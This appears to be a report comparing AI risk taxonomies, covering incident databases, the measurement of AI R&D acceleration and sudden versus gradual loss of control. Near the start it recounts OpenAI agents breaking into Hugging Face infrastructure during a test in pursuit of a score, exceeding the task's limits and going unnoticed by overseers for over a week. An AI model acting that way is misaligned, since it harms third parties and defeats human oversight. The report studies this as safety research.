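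Chan and colleagues' account comes closest of the earlier ones to describing the cause, and OpenAI illustrates its discussion of reward hacking with the same boat race. But no single label is enough. It is more accurate to record a security breach as the loss, a propensity to pursue a score beyond the limits of the task as the cause, and skill at hacking and weak safeguards as the conditions that allowed it. The EU Code divides sources into capabilities, propensities and affordances, which can cover all of these except the loss.

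In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model was given the instructions and software it runs with in ChatGPT. A propensity therefore depends on the setting as well as the model. A rate that a developer measures in one setting could be badly wrong in another, which is a problem for any system card that reports a single figure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

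METR's investigation was also limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week in July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's separate report, so the findings about warning signs and monitoring come from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about possible loss of control, which seems right. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not yet know they were responsible. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it linked them to Hugging Face the next day, more than a week after the attack began. The agents did lose their access when OpenAI intervened. In a full loss of control, intervention would no longer work reliably.

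### A risk without a direct victim

Developers track the automation of AI research because it could make other risks arrive sooner, although nobody is hurt when a model writes good code for training the next model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

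Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability is 24 months away at the current pace and its safeguards need 18 months of work, so they would be ready six months early. If AI doubles the pace of model development but not of safety work, the ability arrives after 12 months and the safeguards are six months late. People harmed in those six months would be victims of a cyberattack or a weapon, and investigators would record that as the harm, not the faster research.

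The main objection is that AI can also speed up work on safeguards. If it speeds up safeguards and model development equally, the safeguards in this example would still be ready first, but by three months instead of six. Whether the speedup is equal is an empirical question, which a measure of how fast models improve can't answer.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this include an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

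Anthropic's recent system cards report that AI research and development is speeding up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have come out since, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so these figures may already be out of date.

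The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and had access to internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9. That figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

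METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. People still ran the research and mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, employees with the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. The gap between 12 and 1.9 supports that view.

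The benchmark figure could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and improvement before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. A separate update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

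Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If acceleration is the danger in this category, publishing what causes it could add to the danger. But secrecy also protects a company's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell which reason led to a given redaction.

METR and Anthropic also disagree about thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. In May, METR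 (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report's argument relied partly on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" too. A doubling of pace would still fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard, so two companies could make the same progress and only one would report crossing its threshold.

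These disputes are partly about classification. Developers list research automation as a capability, which suggests that they could test a model for it before release. But the figure of 1.9 measures a company's output, which depends on its staff, computers and several generations of models. It is therefore evidence of an outcome, available only after the acceleration has begun.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

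People often picture loss of control as a powerful system escaping and defeating every attempt to stop it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe would come abruptly, typically through a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people.

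Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI interact and gradually weaken society. Eventually a shock such as a large cyberattack, which a stronger society would have survived, causes irreversible collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Most of these appear in the older taxonomies, and none requires a model to act against instructions. Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile researchers who study present harms with those who worry about extinction, since the present harms may be early stages of what the second group fears.

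The decisive hypothesis assumes that a system nobody has built could overcome all human resistance. The Hugging Face agents offer only limited support for it, since they coordinated impressively but were working toward a test score and lost their access when OpenAI acted. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it is unwise to wait for direct evidence if the first real case would leave no chance to respond.

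Under the accumulative hypothesis, almost any harm could count as a contribution to a future collapse, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how much damage would cause one. Societies have also recovered from wars, epidemics and depressions. But researchers can test some of the causal links, such as whether repeated exposure to faked video makes people ignore genuine emergency warnings.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another gradual route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to them. For example, a government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would depend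 less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now. The effects could reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can press for laws that weaken workers further. People might permanently lose the power to reverse these changes, even if every AI system had done what its owner asked.

This account of gradual loss of control develops Chan and colleagues' idea of power moving away from people, and David Krueger worked on both papers. It also brings loss of control close to Shelby and colleagues' category of societal harm, which already covers lost income and lost political influence under its macro socio-economic and political headings. Here the losses would fall on nearly everyone rather than on marginalised groups, although people who already have little influence would probably lose it first. The cause is also new, because institutions stop needing people,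 whereas the older categories mostly concern systems that treat people badly. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, the gradual version would belong mainly with labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks, so a reader who looked only under "loss of control" could miss it.

There are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would go so far. Children and retired people keep legal protection without working, so economic usefulness can't be the only basis of rights. Citizens would still vote, own companies and write laws, and they could use AI systems to notice and organise against their loss of influence. The comparison with oil also offers a counterexample, since Norway has remained a democracy with large oil revenues. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any company or country that holds back will lose out to competitors, and that formal rights become easier to ignore once nobody needs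 the cooperation of the people who hold them.

Neither side can settle this with current evidence. Researchers could watch for early signs, such as a fall in the share of national income paid as wages or in the share of taxes paid by workers, but testing a model before release would not detect either.

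## Can one taxonomy hold both kinds of harm?

The AI Risk Repository already holds both kinds of harm in one database, but a single list of headings has proved much harder to build. Slattery and colleagues compared the frameworks they collected with their own scheme of 24 subjects. The frameworks cover 8 of these subjects on average, and the broadest covers 20. The team's attempt at a common scheme produced two taxonomies, one for what a risk concerns and one for how it arises.

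### What the 2022 taxonomy lacked

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic research, and seven preprint servers for English-language work that combined terms for AI, for risk or harm, and for a framework or review. Together with citations and experts' suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts, using software that moved likely candidates up the queue based on their earlier choices. One condition for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records, and they left 9,343 records unscreened. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added another 31 from later recommendations.

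The team excluded frameworks that cover only one category of risk, sector or tool. This presumably rules out schemes devoted to representational harm alone, such as Corvi and colleagues' list of 36 patterns. The Repository therefore collects broad lists and can lack distinctions that only specialists draw.

To sort the risks, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing taxonomy, tried to place every risk in it, changed it where risks didn't fit, and repeated the process. They started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks because it was comprehensive, highly cited and already the product of several revisions. Three groups of risks most often failed to fit:

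- security flaws in AI systems, which became part of a domain on privacy and security;
- competition between developers and failures of governance, which joined the socioeconomic and environmental harms;
- the safety failures and limitations of AI systems, which became a new seventh domain.

The seventh domain contains much of what Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left to other researchers, including models that pursue goals that conflict with people's and models with dangerous capabilities. It also covers unreliability, opacity, the welfare of AI systems and interactions between them.

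The older harms get less detail. Allocative and representational harm, which Barocas and his co-authors distinguished in 2017, share one subdomain, "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", so a hiring model that rejects applicants and an image search that shows only male executives receive the same code. Quality-of-service harm still has its own subdomain, called "unequal performance across groups".

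### Why causes got their own taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues found that some frameworks described how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed particular hazards and harms. Neither kind could cover everything the other did. A category like "deliberate, after deployment" applies to both a faked election video and a nerve agent, so it is too vague to help anyone prepare for either. A list of hazards and harms doesn't record whether anyone intended the harm.

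Slattery and colleagues therefore gave each risk a domain and, separately, three causal labels. The table applies both taxonomies to cases from earlier sections. The placements are this report's judgements, because Slattery and colleagues coded entries in published frameworks rather than events.

| Case | Subdomain | Who or what caused it | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model ranks Black-named applicants lower | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Other: the model ranked, a recruiter acted | Unintentional | After deployment |
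| A gang writes fake bank messages with a model | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| A chatbot agrees with a man's delusion | Overreliance and unsafe use | Other: user and model together | Unintentional | After deployment |
| A novice gets a model's help with a pathogen | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; also dangerous capabilities | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
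| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | AI pursuing its own goals; also multi-agent risks | AI | Intentional for the agents, unintentional for OpenAI | Before deployment |

The pair of taxonomies holds both kinds of harm, since every case has a place. The Hugging Face case is of a type that frameworks tend to neglect, because it arose before deployment and only 13% of the coded risks do. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats that arise during development.

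The domain taxonomy does not fully separate subjects from causes, though. It is supposed to cover effects, but its "malicious actors and misuse" domain describes who acts and why, which the causal labels already record. That domain's subdomain on fraud includes stolen money, student plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, whose victims lose very different things. Weapons appear under both misuse and dangerous capabilities.

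Coders resolved these overlaps by choosing the most relevant subdomain. Only one person coded each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The Repository also doesn't record likelihood or severity. This limits its use for uplift in particular, because it has no field for what the novice could have done without the model, using a textbook and a search engine.

### Three headings or nine

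Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI risks "fall into three categories": malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The wording covers all risks from such systems, but the chapters cover only eight subjects. The 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of capability and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had addressed.

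All four could be restored under the existing headings. Unintended bias would be a malfunction, environmental damage would be a systemic risk, and privacy would be split between several headings. Leaving them out was therefore an editorial choice and doesn't show that the scheme is too small. The three headings are broad enough to cover almost anything, but they don't identify any loss and give a tester little idea of what to look for.

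AIAAIC, which collects media reports of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation, has a more detailed scheme. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as dividing harms into nine categories with 69 sub-categories. Judging by what other researchers have taken from the scheme, most of the nine categories are kinds of loss, such as physical, psychological, reputational or financial harm.

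This suits a record of what happened to people, but like other schemes that sort by loss alone, it groups together harms with different causes. Physical harm covers both a death from a weapon and a death after a chatbot's bad medical advice. Bengio and colleagues' headings would separate these by cause, as malicious use and malfunction. The two schemes complement each other for the same reason that Slattery and colleagues needed two taxonomies.

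### Checking the lists against incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, tested earlier taxonomies on 499 publicly reported incidents. Two researchers coded who was harmed, how, and which human or technical failures contributed, and settled their disagreements by discussion. When a report left the harm unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they coded the decision as a mistake.

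They started by combining AIAAIC's categories with a later taxonomy from Weidinger's team, and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories. They made privacy and security a category, whereas the earlier schemes had treated a privacy violation as one specific harm. They also added a harm called "overburdening ecosystems", which they found in 26 incidents. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-generated stories that they closed their online submissions. The harm to the editors resembles what Shelby and colleagues call increased labour, but that sub-type concerns people struggling with a product they use, and these editors had not chosen to use one.

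Most of the incidents harmed people who, like the editors, had not interacted with the system. Impersonation and identity theft were the most common harm, with 108 incidents, and malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499. Li and colleagues contrast the large share of non-users harmed with a 2024 analysis of 639 incidents involving AI more generally, in which Velázquez and colleagues found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Generative AI may differ in this respect, since a deepfake needs a victim who isn't the user. But the studies also used different methods, since Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents.

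The finding is a reason for a taxonomy to record separately who is harmed. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's abilities mostly address harms to its users, such as false answers. To address harms to everyone else, evaluators also have to study what users do with the model.

Their largest category is "autonomy", a word that already had two meanings in this field. Here it mostly covers impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. Only one of the category's 178 entries is for a loss of autonomy or agency as such.

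Allocative harm is almost absent from the incidents Li and colleagues coded. They coded one as a lost opportunity and one as a loss of benefits. Generative AI may keep people from getting jobs more often than these counts suggest, because incident records are more likely to include harms that a victim or a journalist can see, and a rejected applicant usually can't tell that a model ranked them.

### Counts by domain

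The AI Incident Database, one of Li and colleagues' two sources, publishes counts based on an earlier version of the Repository's taxonomies. Software assigned the labels, and the database's description of the taxonomy is marked provisional. The causal labels cover 988 incidents, and the table compares them with the risks in published frameworks.

| Label | Risks in frameworks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
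| Caused by an AI system | 42% | 71% |
| Caused by a human | 38% | 28% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |

Some of these differences come from the coding. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of risks in the "other" class for cause, while the software put only 8 incidents there. Real events may be easier to classify than abstract risks, but the software may also have attributed the cause to only the person or only the system in cases like the hiring model, where both acted together.

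The totals for the two largest domains, malicious use (283 incidents) and AI system safety (261), can mislead because few of these incidents involve frontier risks. Of the safety incidents, 253 concern systems that were simply unreliable, which leaves eight for misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and the rest. Fraud and disinformation make up 277 of the malicious uses, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. These counts assume one label per incident. They suggest that the harms developers test for most thoroughly are among the rarest in the public record.

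### A taxonomy from Reddit

Incident databases depend on somebody filing or publishing a report. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for complaints that never become such reports. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then grouped their topics into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, without using an existing taxonomy.

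Rowe and colleagues report that the result reliably covers the risks in established expert taxonomies, and they discuss the Repository as one of these. The result also contains finer distinctions, especially between kinds of privacy violation. Over the 18 months they saw growing concern about agents that leak data, employers that adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The grief is a good test of the older categories because the loss is clearly interpersonal but comes from withdrawing a product, while most of the categories concern what a system does when it is running.

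Coverage of expert-defined risks is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team counts anxiety about AI as a harm when a post expresses real distress, so a person who dreads human extinction can supply an entry on catastrophe, even though the dread is the only harm that has occurred. The selection was also loose. In a check of 100 posts, only 70% of the model's harm labels were correct, so the 575,000 posts may include about 170,000 that don't belong. The team accepted these errors to miss as few harms as possible, and expected later sorting to remove them. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the public.

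### Harms that leave no record

A harm that has never happened cannot appear in a collection of incidents or complaints. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no such accident. In that case, ranking risks by the number of recorded incidents would put this one last.

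Slow harms also leave few records. The databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition requires it to be sudden, so the gradual devaluation of illustrators' work doesn't qualify, though a particular copyright violation does. Li and colleagues found only two incidents of environmental harm, a count that reflects the definition more than the energy that data centres use.

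Developers need threat models to cover the first gap, but threat models have the opposite weakness. A decade without a rare catastrophe doesn't refute a forecast of one, so a mistaken forecast can stay on the list indefinitely. A taxonomy of both kinds of harm should therefore mark which entries rest on events and which on reasoning, much as Weidinger and colleagues labeled risks "observed" or "anticipated". Otherwise, a reader could mistake the six incidents of cyberattack and mass harm for a measure of how much the risk matters.

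### When a mapping fails

Some researchers keep separate lists and publish a table that maps one to the other. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took the prompts for *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* from AILuminate, which sorts requests by forbidden content. They assigned each AILuminate hazard to one of the EU Code's systemic risks so they could report how well models refuse harmful requests by systemic risk.

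| Risk in the EU Code | AILuminate hazards assigned to it | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Indiscriminate weapons | Largely |
| Cyber offence | Intellectual property violations; privacy violations | No |
| Harmful manipulation | The other 12, including violent crimes, self-harm, hate, pornography and specialised advice | Mostly no |
| Loss of control | None | No counterpart |

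Copying a novel or revealing somebody's address doesn't require an attack on a computer network, and the prompt tests only whether a model will give out the material. Election advice plausibly fits under manipulation, and defamation might. Instructions for assault don't, because an assault doesn't require changing anyone's mind.

Because of these errors, the benchmark's "cyber offence" score comes entirely from prompts about privacy and intellectual property. A regulator could read a low failure rate as reassurance about hacking, which those prompts didn't test. Galisai and colleagues describe the hazards as falling within three risks that the Code defines, and conclude that developers don't appear to address any of the three adequately. The scores can't support that conclusion for cyber offence. None of the three headings suited hate or self-harm, so an "unmatched" row would have been more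 accurate.

Loss of control has no counterpart in AILuminate because AILuminate's hazards describe content that a user asks for, while loss of control concerns what a system does when people try to correct it. Pairing the categories differently wouldn't help, since AILuminate has no prompts on the subject.

### Two fields that seldom discuss each other

Taxonomies also differ because different researchers write them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. AI safety has no such conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

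One of them then read every title and abstract and labeled each paper with up to three risks. Only the ethics papers dealt much with automated decisions that people can't appeal, algorithmic management at work, or the collection of data without consent. Tampering with a model's reward signal, collusion between agents and recursive self-improvement appeared almost entirely in the safety papers.

Ethics and safety researchers both study opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though often with different aims. On open models, for instance, ethics papers tend to focus on accountability and safety papers on misuse. A taxonomy could put each of these subjects under a single heading, but that heading would cover two research questions.

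Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They classed papers that scored below 3 on both as "disengaged", and 95.4% of papers fell into this group. Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, 72 combined the concerns without much discussion of the other field, and 32 engaged with the other field without combining the concerns, in many cases to reject its framing.

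"Disengaged" is a harsh word for a low score, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. Researchers studying how image classifiers handle noise may have no reason to mention ethics. The figure measures how seldom papers discuss the other field, not the reasons for it.

Relying on a language model affects the headline less than the details. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model was only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found the explanations convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are not an independent check, since they had seen the model's answers. Still, if one in every hundred disengaged papers was misplaced, the disengaged share would fall only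 to about 94.4%. The same error would add 34 papers to the 163, an increase of a fifth, so comparisons among those 163 are much less secure.

Co-authorship data also suggest that AI safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields, so individuals seem to cross the boundary more readily than teams do. For example, Kasirzadeh and Shalaleh Rismani both wrote with Bengio and colleagues, and Rismani had previously worked on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy.

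### Sharing a record without merging the lists

The best argument for a shared scheme is that protection against one harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 observation that methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety team that measures only toxicity would count this as an improvement. If the scheme includes both harms, someone is more likely to check for bias after reducing toxicity. A shared scheme can also reveal gaps, as the Repository did by showing how few frameworks mention interactions between AI systems.

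Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the fields apart, and both apply to taxonomies. Some ethics researchers hold that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people AI is already harming. In a single ranked list, a risk that might kill millions would nearly always rank above a lost job interview, even if the evidence for that risk were weak. Some engineers find demands for justice or inclusion too general to act on. They might fill a shared list with the harms that are easiest to test for.

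Separate lists let each group keep the detail it needs. Corvi and colleagues' patterns would be useless to a virologist, and a weapons threshold would be of little use to someone auditing a hiring tool. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems, but accept that merging the communities or their values may not be feasible or desirable.

A shared record with separate fields would meet most of these objections. Golpayegani and colleagues have built something close to what this would require, a machine-readable vocabulary that links a use of AI to its risks. The table shows what such a record might contain for two very different cases.

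| Field | Hiring model | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A job interview | Life and health |
| Bearer | Applicants from one racial group | Anyone exposed, mostly people who never used the model |
| Who acts | A recruiter, on the model's ranking | An attacker, on the model's advice |
| Source in the model | A biased tendency | Knowledge of biology |
| Compared with | Human recruiters | Textbooks, web search and other models |
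| Evidence | Matched applications | Laboratory trials and expert judgement; no known attack |

Neither case has to go under a heading made for the other, and a tester can still search the record by whichever field matters. Such a record would take more work than a list, and coders would disagree about some entries, as they did over the incidents involving children. A company would still have to decide how much to spend on each harm. It could keep separate budgets for the two kinds of testing, so that a new trial on pathogens didn't have to replace an audit of its hiring tool.
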